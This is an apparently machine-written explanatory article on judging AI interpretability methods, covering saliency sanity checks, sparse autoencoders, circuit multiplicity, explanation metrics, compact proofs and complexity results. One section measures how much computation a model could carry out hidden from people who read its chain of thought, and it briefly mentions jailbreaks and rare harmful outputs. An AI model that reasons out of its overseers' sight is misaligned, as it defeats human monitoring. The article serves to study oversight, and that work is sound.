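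Two of the methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced almost the same heatmaps with random weights as with trained ones. These heatmaps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines without using a network. The outline of a bird looks like a good explanation for the answer "bird", so people had found the heatmaps convincing. Two other methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, passed both tests. With some of the rest, the bird stayed visible even though parts of the picture that had counted in favour of the answer now counted against it. Looking at the heatmaps was therefore a poor way to check them.

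Randomisation tests can mislead too. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that their results depend on the task. It used pictures of two objects, only one of which determined the correct answer. Guided Backpropagation passed on this task, because it highlighted the right object and its heatmaps looked different for a random network. The paper accepts the basic idea that nobody should use a heatmap to explain a network that doesn't influence the heatmap.

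### Readable features in random networks

In 2025, researchers ran the same kind of check on sparse autoencoders. Researchers usually judge an autoencoder's features by having a language model write a short description of each one, based on the texts that activate it. A language model then uses the description to predict where the feature will be active in other texts. If the predictions are accurate, the feature counts as interpretable.

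In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied this procedure to language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and to copies with random weights. In the larger models, features from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained ones. As a control, they fed trained models fresh random numbers in place of every word, and the scores fell almost to chance.

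A random network can yield readable features because its input text already has structure. The word "balloon" enters the network as the same list of numbers each time, so it tends to produce similar activations, and an autoencoder can give the word its own feature. The description "active on the word *balloon*" is correct, but it describes the text rather than anything the network has learned. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks were mostly active on one word or a few. In the trained models, features in later layers depended less on particular words.

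Because of that difference, the result doesn't show that sparse autoencoders learn nothing from trained models, and Heap and colleagues explicitly don't claim that it does. They conclude only that a high average score isn't evidence of learned computation unless a random network scores much lower. Trained and random networks may still differ on another measure, or when another kind of network is tested. They cite earlier work in which autoencoders found far more meaningful structure in transformers trained on chess than in random ones.

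### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

An autoencoder can also fail to find features that are known to be there. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations by adding together about 20 features at a time from a list of 3,200. They then trained four kinds of autoencoder on these activations and set the number of features each would look for. In the more realistic version, where some features appeared far more often than others, all four kinds reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations, which researchers would normally consider a good result. But three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. All four found mainly the most common features.

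When every feature was equally common, the fourth kind of sparse autoencoder recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 features, while one of the other kinds recovered only 3. A report that "sparse autoencoders found no feature for deception" therefore means little unless the researchers state which kind they used and how common the feature would have been in the texts they trained the autoencoder on.

On activations from real language models, nobody has a list of the true features. Korznikov and colleagues instead compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which they had fixed some parts at random values, or kept them close to those values:

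| Measure | Partly random version | Ordinary autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Variation reproduced | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The researchers still trained some parts of every baseline, and those parts could learn to make good use of the random ones. The small differences therefore show that scores on these four measures would barely change if an autoencoder's features were largely random, not that ordinary autoencoders learn nothing.

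Other researchers tested whether the features are useful in practice by comparing them with simpler methods for the same task. One task was *steering*, which means changing a model's activations so that the model writes more about a chosen topic. *AxBench* (2025) found that even simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders at steering. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) examined another task, training small classifiers to detect some property of a text from a model's activations. Korznikov and colleagues list this paper among the studies in which the features generalised poorly.

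Sparse autoencoders have since done better at steering. To steer a model towards a topic, a researcher usually chooses a feature by its label. A label that correctly describes which texts activate a feature can still be wrong about what the feature does to the model's output. When *Steering LLMs?* (2026) labelled the features by a different method, sparse autoencoders did about as well as LoRA, one of *AxBench*'s baselines, which trains a small number of additional weights. The earlier failure was therefore at least partly due to the labels. But LoRA is only one of the baselines, and even this paper says that sparse autoencoders are not the cure-all that people once hoped for.

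More recent evidence on using sparse autoencoders to investigate models is less encouraging. Sheshadri and colleagues found that they generally helped little, with some exceptions. In one group of models that were sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts without an autoencoder and 8 of 16 with one, but in 14 or 15 of 16 with each of three other tools. Karvonen and colleagues found no benefit for natural behaviours. A failed search with a sparse autoencoder is therefore weak evidence that a model is opaque, because such searches often find nothing even when there is something to find.

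### One network with thousands of explanations

An explanation can also pass a demanding test without being the only one that does. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a single network to compute the exclusive-or function and counted the explanations that fitted it. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to search almost completely.

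Their first search started by listing the possible circuits in the network and running each one with everything else removed. Of these circuits, 85 gave the right answer every time. They then looked for ways to assign a logical step to each neuron in a circuit, such as "both inputs are 1", that agreed with the neuron's activations. They found an average of 535.8 ways per circuit, or 45,543 explanations in all.

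In the second search, the researchers started with two step-by-step methods for computing exclusive or and looked for neurons that might carry out the intermediate steps. To test a candidate, they replaced the neurons' activations with those from another input and checked whether the output changed as expected under the method. They found 159 ways of matching steps to neurons that passed perfectly, including some for each method. Most of the explanations from the two searches conflict, because they describe different methods or place the same method in different neurons.

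When the researchers increased the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations from the first search rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, but not to one. All these networks are toys, and nobody has shown that language models have the same problem to the same degree. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models should show why. In a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 circuits in the last few layers alone.

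Part of the problem is that the first search tests only whether a circuit can do the job alone. If a network contains two parts that can each compute exclusive or, both will pass, even if only one of them affects the complete network's output. A stricter test would ablate one part and leave the rest in place. If the output doesn't change, the network doesn't need that part, and an explanation that credits it with the result is incomplete at best. Choosing the smallest circuit isn't enough, because several explanations in these experiments were equally simple.

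Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the explanation. An engineer who wants to predict or change a network's answers can use any explanation that makes this possible, even if a rival works equally well. Someone who claims that an explanation describes how the network actually produces its answers has to rule out the rivals. The results don't support the claim that a network is inexplicable in either case, because having thousands of explanations is a different problem from having none.

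### What to report when an explanation fails

Suppose a bank asks two analysts why its model refuses some applicants with good repayment records, and they can't find out. Their report would be useful as evidence if it contained the following details:

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | The exact question, the cases, and what would have counted as an answer | Which facts led to each of 50 refusals; an answer must predict what happens when somebody changes those facts |
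| Tools | The methods, their versions and settings, and the access the analysts had | The weights, two published methods, and permission to run the model on altered applications |
| Effort | The people, time and computing power, and why they stopped | Two analysts for three weeks, a limit set in advance |
| Known success rate | How often the same people and tools succeed on similar models with known answers | They found the planted rule in 14 of 20 test models |
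| Baselines | What a simple method achieves on the same cases, and what the tools report for a random network | Changing one fact at a time explained 6 of the 50 refusals; the tools reported a rule for 1 of 20 random networks |

The analysts should not know in advance which models are tests, or they might try harder on those. The baselines also correct the report's main claim. If changing one fact at a time explains six refusals, only the other 44 remain unexplained, and the analysts should have tried that simple method first.

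A reader can use these numbers to work out how likely it is that one of the 44 has a short explanation that the attempt missed. If the odds were even before the attempt, a success rate of 14 in 20, or 70%, lowers the probability to 23%. Twenty test models don't determine the success rate precisely, though. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 88%, which puts the probability of a missed explanation between 11% and 35%. If the report left out the test models, the reader would know only that two people had looked for three weeks and found nothing, which supports "not yet explained" but no stronger claim.

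## Measuring how much of a model has been explained

Many attempts to explain a model succeed only in part, so people want to know how much they have explained. A claim such as "we understand 1% of it" has no definite meaning without a unit, because it could refer to 1% of the neurons, of the model's performance or of its behaviour. Choosing the unit is also a problem. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) argues that researchers still need a clearer account of what computation in a network consists of.

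Even with an agreed unit, a share and a count can move in opposite directions. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 language models need for each token (a word or piece of a word) to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9%. The share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the count rose about twentyfold. The larger model therefore looks easier to explain when judged by share, but harder when judged by count.

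### Predicting a neuron's activations from its description

In 2023 OpenAI had GPT-4 write a short description of each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older language model. OpenAI then had a language model predict each neuron's activity from its description, much as researchers later did to score autoencoder features. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activity, which is 1 if they rise and fall together exactly and about 0 if they are unrelated. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. Descriptions of just over 1,000 neurons, or a third of one percent, scored at least 0.8.

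A high score is evidence that the description fits the neuron's activity on the tested texts. The strength of that evidence depends on the scoring formula and on how the researchers chose the texts. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows why with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron is active on the dogs and the cat, so the correct description is "pet".

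| Description | Recall: share of activating pictures that it fits | Precision: share of fitting pictures that activate the neuron | Overlap: pictures that do both ÷ pictures that do either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Researchers often show people only the pictures that activate a neuron most and ask whether the description fits. This measures only recall, so "animal" would get a perfect score for a neuron that responds only to dogs.

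The problem is worse for neurons that are rarely active. Suppose a neuron is active on 2,000 of a million texts, and its description fits those and another 2,000. The description is twice as broad as it should be, and its overlap is 0.5, but it is correct for 99.8% of the texts. A common shortcut is to test the description on equal numbers of top-activating and random texts. With 25 of each, the test has only a 5% chance of including any text that the description wrongly covers.

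Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scoring methods by deleting half of a correct description's matches, or adding as many wrong ones, and checking whether the score fell. Only five methods, including overlap and correlation, passed both tests. Correlation failed with the shortcut that OpenAI had used for its scores. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, had already found high error rates even in the descriptions that GPT-4 was most confident about.

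Like the feature labels used for steering, a description of when a neuron is active leaves out what the neuron does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. The description would be the same whether the neuron made a capital letter more likely in the next word or helped to count sentences. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found a neuron that adds the word "John" to a model's output in two unrelated contexts, one about a password-cracking program and one about who wrote a book of the Bible. An automated description of the neuron's activity leaves the name out. Huang and colleagues intervened on neurons to test whether the neurons played the role their descriptions suggested, and found little or no causal effect. More recent tests are broader. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, for instance, Tigges, Kowal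 and colleagues (2026) also use descriptions to compose new inputs.

### Replacing part of a model with its explanation

Another approach is to remove a part of the model, put the explanation in its place and see how much worse the model predicts text. For example, researchers can replace a layer's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them. They usually report the loss recovered:

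loss recovered = 1 − (loss with the replacement − original loss) ÷ (loss with the part ablated − original loss)

Suppose a model's loss is 2.0. It rises to 2.5 with the replacement, and to 7.0 if the researchers set the part's activations to zero. The replacement then recovers 1 − 0.5/5 = 90% of the loss. But if the researchers instead fix the part's activations at their average values, the loss might rise only to 3.0, and the same replacement recovers 1 − 0.5/1 = 50%. Setting activations to zero can damage a model so badly that even a poor replacement gets a high score.

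The remaining 10% can also matter more than it seems. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, points out that a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because the lower the loss already is, the more training it takes to reduce it further. Bushnaq estimated that a language model with one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time inserted usually predicted only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power. Leo Gao agreed that this is a better way to compare losses, and called figures based on zero ablation "misleadingly big". Neel Nanda replied that it is hard to convert losses into computing power reliably.

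A single figure can also hide large differences between parts of a model. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tested a crosscoder on a small model that writes children's stories. A crosscoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder but uses one list of features for many layers. The one tested recovered more than 90% of the loss in the first layer but only 13% in the last.

A high score shows that the replacement does nearly the same job as the original part on average, but not that anyone understands the replacement. An exact copy of the part would recover 100% of the loss and explain nothing, so the score is useful only alongside a measure of how simple the replacement is. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports both, plotting loss against the size of the circuit that achieves it. The paper also warns that circuits built from replacements may reflect the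 researchers' chosen abstractions as well as the model's mechanisms. To address this, it proposes training models in which most weights are zero, so that researchers can trace small circuits without replacing anything.

### Predicting behaviour on new or altered inputs

An explanation should also help people predict what the model will do in cases not used to develop the explanation. To test this, researchers can change a prompt or write an unusual one, ask for a prediction, and then run the model. OpenAI warned that even its high-scoring descriptions could do very badly on unfamiliar texts because they only describe a correlation.

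The score has to allow for what people can predict without the explanation. One way to do this is

share of errors removed = (errors without the explanation − errors with it) ÷ errors without it

If a chatbot refuses 95 of 100 dangerous requests, someone who always predicts a refusal makes five errors. An analyst who uses an explanation and makes four errors has removed only 20% of the errors, even though being right 96% of the time sounds like nearly complete understanding. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) proposes a similar check of whether people learn more from the explanation than from simply reading the prompt. All three tools in the experiments by Karvonen and colleagues described earlier failed a test of this kind.

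A high score shows that the explanation is useful for inputs like the ones in the test, but not that it describes the model's internal steps. An experienced user may predict a chatbot's answers well without knowing anything about its weights. The choice of inputs matters even more here than for descriptions of neurons. testingthewaters would like to see results for nonsense text, for rare tokens that make models behave strangely, and for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

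Some researchers now care more about practical results than about complete explanations. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the shift by Google DeepMind's interpretability team from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to solving particular problems, with experiments to measure progress.

### One model, three percentages

These measures can disagree widely about one model. All the figures in the following example are invented.

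A chatbot has 10,000 neurons. Researchers have written descriptions for 9,000 of them that pass the kind of test described above, so they have explained 90% of the model by neuron count.

They then replace the activations of those 9,000 neurons with the values that the descriptions predict, and set the other 1,000 to zero. The loss rises from 2.0 to 4.0. With all 10,000 neurons set to zero, it is 7.0. The explanation therefore recovers 1 − 2/5 = 60% of the loss. This is less than 90% because small errors in the descriptions add up, and because the neurons without descriptions contribute more to the model's performance, on average, than the others.

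In 50 of a million test conversations, the chatbot gives instructions for making a poison. The researchers use their descriptions to pick the 50 conversations where they expect this, and get one right. By this measure, they have explained 2% of the behaviour.

| Measure | Calculation | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| Count of neurons | 9,000 ÷ 10,000 | 90% |
| Loss recovered | 1 − (4.0 − 2.0) ÷ (7.0 − 2.0) | 60% |
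| Prediction of the rare behaviour | 1 ÷ 50 | 2% |

All three figures could be correct. Perhaps 20 of the neurons without descriptions produce the poison instructions and are inactive in every other conversation. They make up 0.2% of the neurons, so they hardly affect the count, and they hardly affect the average loss either. If a replacement got those 50 conversations so wrong that the loss in each rose by 5, the average over a million conversations would rise by only 0.00025, and the loss recovered would fall by 0.005 percentage points.

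Overall accuracy would hide the failure too. The researchers missed 49 of the dangerous conversations and wrongly picked 49 harmless ones, so they classified 99.99% of the million conversations correctly. Someone who predicted that the chatbot would never give such instructions would have been right slightly more often.

### Why rare cases matter most for safety

For some purposes, the average is the right measure. A developer who wants to run a model more cheaply by leaving out neurons needs to know how much worse its typical predictions will get. The average is the wrong measure for safety because the harm is concentrated in a few cases. With ten million conversations a day, the invented chatbot would give out poison instructions in about 500 of them. Developers are also likely to notice and correct frequent faults, so the ones they don't know about tend to be rare.

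A behaviour that is rare in a test may also be common in use, because people who want poison instructions will look for prompts that produce them and share what they find. Researchers therefore cannot estimate the risk by multiplying the test rate by the number of users.

Testing more conversations helps only up to a point. To be 95% confident that a behaviour occurs less than once in a million conversations, testers need about three million conversations without it, and these must resemble the ones people will have. An explanation would be most valuable here if it could reveal a dangerous behaviour that no test had triggered, but a high average score for the explanation is little evidence that it can.

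### Proving a bound from an explanation

A mathematical proof can cover every input in a defined set, including the rare ones. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned this into a way of grading explanations. They used an explanation to prove that a model's accuracy is at least some number, and gave the proof two grades:

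tightness = proven accuracy ÷ true accuracy

length = number of operations a computer needs to check the bound

A good explanation of a model should make it possible to prove a high lower bound on its accuracy quickly. Without understanding the model, we can only prove the trivial bound of 0% immediately, or prove the exact accuracy by running the model on every input, which is the longest possible proof.

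The researchers trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63, a task with 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences. They studied the weights of one model and found that it gives each number a weighting, which grows by a factor of about 3.4 when the number goes up by one. The model then copies the numbers in proportion to their weightings, so the largest one dominates. Measurements on the other models confirmed the explanation.

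They then wrote 102 kinds of proof, which used the explanation to different degrees. In one, they showed that a model that is right on certain simpler sequences, with at most three different numbers, must also be right on more complicated ones. This cut the work by a factor of about four million. Shorter proofs used more of the explanation, such as the finding that the weighting depends almost entirely on a number's size.

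| Proof | Proven accuracy, average | Operations, roughly | Unexplained dimensions, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 99.9% | 140 trillion | 1 billion |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 95.3% | 34 million | 16,000 |
| One of the shortest proofs, using most of the explanation | 70.2% | 2 million | 8,000 |

The last column gives the researchers' measure of understanding, the number of unexplained dimensions. These are the numbers someone would still need to describe the model's behaviour fully, assuming the structure used in the proof is correct. Shorter proofs generally left fewer dimensions unexplained. Among proofs of the same kind, the bound was tighter when the explanation fitted the model more closely.

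Wrong explanations are much less likely to score well on this measure than on the others. The proof assumes worst-case values for everything the explanation leaves out, so a wrong explanation produces a weak bound rather than a false one. A high bound from a short proof therefore shows that the explanation captures structure that the model has.

A low bound is harder to interpret, because even a nearly correct explanation can produce one. When Gross and colleagues replaced three of a model's matrices with simple approximations, each error was small, but the worst possible combination of errors was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the bound useless. They suspect that many networks have no short, readable reason why such errors don't build up from layer to layer.

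Even a good bound on average accuracy allows rare failures. A model proven to be at least 95.3% accurate could still be wrong on about 787,000 of the 16.8 million sequences. Researchers could instead prove a statement about the dangerous cases, but they would have to define those cases formally, which is easy for "the wrong number" but very hard for "dangerous advice".

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs because they reward accuracy and simplicity together. Compact proofs can also help settle disputes between rival explanations. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied networks that learn to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Two earlier papers had described different algorithms for the same kind of network, and neither explanation alone yielded a useful bound on accuracy.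 Wu and colleagues found structure that both papers had missed. Their explanation gave a proof that ran three times faster than trying every input, but it guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for only 45% of the networks.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to a layer of ReLU neurons in networks that add numbers as on a clock face. It found that each neuron in effect computes the area of one rectangle under a curve, and that the layer adds these areas to approximate the total area under the curve.

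In all this work, people had to write a new kind of proof for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* outlines a way to build proofs automatically from a crosscoder. So far the errors are too large to prove anything useful about a whole model, although the bounds are meaningful within a single layer.

The nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC) asks for an estimate instead of a proof. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) counts an explanation as good if it lets someone estimate a model's accuracy from its weights at least as precisely as they could by testing random inputs with the same amount of computation. One network with ten parameters picks the smaller of two numbers. The researchers calculated from its weights, in a handful of operations, that it fails about once in 13,000 cases. Measuring that rate directly would have taken tens of thousands of tests. They believe they more or less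 fully understand a model with 32 parameters. For a 432-parameter model that finds the second-largest of ten numbers, they worked out what several neurons do and even built a better network by hand, but they could not adequately estimate the original's accuracy. By this standard, describing most of a language model's neurons would still be far from a full explanation.

### How much a model can compute between readable steps

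Some claims of opacity concern how much a model could do without anyone being able to follow it. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read this *chain of thought*. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so a long series of dependent steps has to go through the written text. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures a model's *opaque serial depth*, which is the length of the longest computation the model can perform without passing through something readable.

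To calculate the depth, they break the network down into simple steps. Each step combines two numbers, such as by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function such as ReLU to one number. Steps that can happen at the same time count as one. Strictly, the depth is that of the shallowest arrangement of steps that computes the same function, with a size limit to rule out a huge table of ready-made answers. Nobody can find that arrangement for a real network, so the published figures are upper bounds.

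Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a network with one input, two hidden layers of four ReLU neurons each, and one output:

- The first hidden layer multiplies and applies ReLU, which takes 2 steps.
- The second multiplies, adds four numbers and applies ReLU. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because two pairs can be added at once and then their sums, so this layer takes 4 steps.
- The output multiplies and adds four numbers, which takes 3 steps.

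If people can read only the input and the output, the depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. If they could also read the activations of both hidden layers, the longest unreadable stretch would be 4 steps.

For Google's Gemma 3 models, with the input and output tokens as the readable points and texts of the maximum length, the upper bounds are:

| Model | Parameters | Opaque serial depth, at most |
|---|---|---|
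| Gemma 3 1B | 1 billion | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 billion | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12 billion | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 11,662 |

More parameters do not always mean more depth. A mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, had 91 billion parameters but a depth of at most 4,096. The researchers calculated this figure with an automatic tool. For Gemma 3 12B, the tool gives 11,268, about 29% more than their calculation by hand.

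A low depth limits how long a chain of reasoning can stay hidden, but it doesn't show that anyone understands the steps, since a shallow network can do a huge number of calculations in parallel. A model with high depth may not use it for hidden reasoning.

The result also depends on what counts as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the user has to specify this, because no precise technical definition exists. They suggest checking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the supposedly readable part alone, and whether training pushed that part to resemble human language. They expect chains of thought to count as readable for now, but warn that this could change if developers greatly increase the training that rewards only correct answers. If the chain of thought stopped counting as readable, the bound for Gemma 3 1B would rise from 4,490 to roughly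 4.5 million for a chain of 1,000 tokens, with no change to the network's architecture.

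## When "it cannot be explained" is justified

Only an argument that covers every method can show that an explanation is impossible. Computer scientists have proved such results for some questions about neural networks. Other writers argue, more broadly and less exactly, that any system as capable as a large language model would be about as hard to explain.

### Problems with no quick general method

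Complexity theory studies how the time needed to solve a type of problem grows with the problem's size, n. When n is 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000 steps. A method that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, which would take a computer doing a billion steps a second 40 trillion years. Theorists count a method as quick if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.

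For many problems, finding a solution seems hard but checking one is quick. The class of such problems is called NP, and the hardest of them are *NP-complete*, so a quick method for any one of these would yield a quick method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method or proved that it can't exist, but most computer scientists believe it doesn't. Researchers can therefore show that a question about models is hard by proving that a quick way to answer it would also give a quick way to solve an NP-complete problem.

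### The smallest change that would reverse a decision

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, used this theory to compare decision trees, linear models and neural networks. One of their questions is how much of an input would have to change to reverse the model's decision. For a model M, an input x made up of 0s and 1s, and a number k, it reads:

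Is there an input y that differs from x in at most k places, with M(y) ≠ M(x)?

A refused loan applicant might ask for the smallest number of missing documents that would change the decision. Suppose a linear model gives 4 points for a payslip, 3 for a bank statement, 2 for a tenancy agreement and 1 for a phone bill, and accepts anyone with at least 6 points. An applicant who sent only the phone bill has 1 point. Adding the payslip makes 5 and adding the bank statement makes 8, so the applicant needs two more documents. Taking the most valuable changes first gives the right answer for every linear model. For a decision tree, a computer can work backwards from the final decisions, recording at each branching point the fewest changes that lead to a different decision.

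Neither method works for networks in general. Suppose a bank has six concerns about an applicant, and either of two documents settles each one:

| Concern | Documents that settle it |
|---|---|
| 1 | A or B |
| 2 | A or C |
| 3 | A or D |
| 4 | B or E |
| 5 | C or F |
| 6 | D or G |

The bank's network has one hidden neuron for each concern, such as

h₁ = ReLU(1 − A − B)

which is 1 if the applicant has sent neither document and 0 otherwise. The network accepts the application if all six neurons are 0. An applicant who has sent nothing and takes the most valuable document first will start with A, which settles three concerns. The other three then need one document each, which makes four in all. But B, C and D settle everything between them. Two documents are never enough, because concerns 4, 5 and 6 have no document in common.

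A computer can try all 128 combinations of seven documents, but trying all 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of 100 documents would take 40 trillion years. The bank's puzzle is a case of vertex cover, an NP-complete problem. In vertex cover, some points are joined by lines, and the task is to choose as few points as possible so that every line has a chosen point at one or both ends. Here the documents are the points and the concerns are the lines. One can turn any such drawing into a network in the same way, so a quick method that found the smallest change for every network would also solve vertex cover quickly. Barceló and colleagues use the same problem to prove their result.

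The table compares the models on four questions. "Easy" means that a quick method exists. "Hard" means that no method is quick for every model of that type, if the usual assumptions of complexity theory are correct.

| Question about one decision | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that would reverse it? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Do these particular facts guarantee it? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
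| What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees it? | Hard | Easy | Harder still |
| How many of all possible inputs with these facts would the model accept? | Easy | Hard | Hard |

"Harder still" means that the question would probably stay hard even for a computer that could solve any NP problem instantly. The questions are never easier for networks than for trees or linear models, which fits the common view that networks are less interpretable. Whether trees or linear models are easier depends on the question, so neither is more interpretable overall. Under a further unproved assumption, finding the smallest change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6.

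### Finding circuits inside a network

These four questions are about inputs and outputs. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked how hard it is to find the parts of a network that do a particular job:

| Task | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Find a circuit below a given size that alone produces the network's output for one input | Hard |
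| Find one that does so for every input | Harder still |
| Find a small set of neurons whose ablation changes the output for one input | Hard |
| Find neurons that are active on one set of inputs and inactive on another | Easy |
| Find a circuit of any size that produces the output for one input, and one neuron it cannot do without | Easy |

The hard tasks remain hard for networks with few layers. For the smallest circuit, even getting reliably close to the right size is hard.

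The last task shows that asking for less can make a question much easier. A computer can remove neurons one at a time until the output changes. The neurons left just before the last removal form a working circuit, and that circuit needs the last neuron removed. For a network with 10,000 neurons, this takes at most 10,000 steps. The circuit may contain many neurons it doesn't need, but an engineer has a working circuit and a place to intervene.

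Adolfi and colleagues think this explains the mixed results of ACDC, a circuit-finding method tested on networks with known mechanisms. Because ACDC removes one component at a time, it runs quickly and is well suited to the easy version, but it is unlikely to solve the hard tasks. The difference between one input and every input may also explain why circuits that match a network on tested examples often fail on others.

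### What worst-case results leave open

All these theorems are about the worst case. They show that no method is quick for every network, which would be true even if only a few networks were hard. The bank's network is hard because its designer built it out of a puzzle, and the theorems don't show that gradient descent produces networks like it. Barceló and colleagues list this worst-case focus as a limitation of their work.

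The theorems also cannot show that any one network is hard to explain, because they describe how the work grows as networks get larger, and a finished language model has a fixed size. Some NP-complete problems are also manageable in practice. Engineers routinely use programs called SAT solvers on one of them, and Adolfi and colleagues point out that researchers could translate some circuit-finding tasks into a form these programs accept.

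Training may give networks a structure that makes circuits easy to find. Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this, because existing methods often disagree or find circuits that are not faithful. But weak methods would also produce such failures. The researchers conclude that their results "should not paralyze efforts to interpret neural network models".

People often don't need the answer that is hard to find. The applicant who sends four documents instead of three still gets the loan, and can check in advance that four are enough by running the network once.

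A network can carry out any computation, including one designed to hide a secret. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some networks therefore have properties that no efficient inspection can find.

Complexity results therefore support a claim between "beyond present methods" and "impossible in principle". They rule out any fast method that works on every network, including methods not yet invented, but they leave open slow methods and fast methods that work only on some networks. Someone who says that a particular language model cannot be explained would have to show that it is one of the hard cases.

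### Whether any capable system would be as hard to explain

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, and others have blamed the opacity of language models on the "giant inscrutable matrices" of numbers inside them. Some of these critics want developers to build AI out of something more readable. In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2023) replied that a better alternative probably doesn't exist, and objected to how mysterious the phrase sounds.

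Part of the reply is that every generally intelligent system we know of, from animal brains to language models, consists of a huge number of simple connected units. Within a few years, neural networks surpassed hand-written programs at tasks such as translation. Among systems made of such units, those that multiply matrices in a fixed order may be the easiest to study. Brain cells, by contrast, fire at irregular times, and measuring the strength of even one connection can be a major undertaking.

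1a3orn mainly argues that the difficulty comes from what a model learns. A network trained on pictures develops detectors for lines, then curves, then eyes and faces. People can write about anything that exists, could exist or could not exist, so a model that predicts text well has to represent far more than that. 1a3orn therefore predicts that any model that predicts text as well as a transformer will present "great initial interpretive difficulty", whatever it is made of. 1a3orn specifies "initial" because they also believe that everything can be understood. An astronomer in 1600 might have called the planets' movements inscrutable after looking at Tycho Brahe's tables, but Kepler found his laws in them.

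In a 2025 comment on *Glass box learners want to be black box* (Wyeth, 2025), Steven Byrnes asked whether inscrutability had been inevitable all along, using the example that tyres are usually black. Programmers could write such facts into an AI's source code, but the code would become horribly complicated, because the world is complicated. Otherwise, the code has to describe a way of learning them. That code might be short and clear, but GPT-3 is inscrutable even though the code that trained it was short and clear too.

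Both arguments show that a capable system must have a long description, but a long description can be readable, as an encyclopedia is. Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand as explicit statements, produced an enormous knowledge base, yet a reader could look up the entry on tyres and correct it. But nobody has got Cyc to do what language models do. Byrnes's dilemma also leaves out systems that learn for themselves but store what they learn in a form people can search. Byrnes allowed that learning could work in a more legible way, but thought this had more to do with the theory of learning than with how a system stores its knowledge.

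In a post, Cole Wyeth suspects that even a short, transparent learning algorithm will look like noise once it has learned enough, but calls the argument "intuitive speculation". One reason is Shane Legg's theorem that a program that can learn to predict every sequence up to some level of complexity must itself be about that complex. Another is that a perfectly compressed file looks random, since any visible pattern could be used to compress it further. If learning is a form of compression, a system should look more random the better it has learned.

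Legg's theorem is also about length. The argument from compression is more relevant because it gives a reason a successful learner might store its knowledge in an unreadable form. But it applies fully only to perfect compression, and trained networks are far from that. The digit-reading network described earlier could be trained to nearly the same accuracy in a form less than half a percent of the size. Looking random doesn't make something opaque either. A compressed text file looks like noise when opened directly, but the right program turns it back into text in a second.

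### Transformers with mostly zero weights

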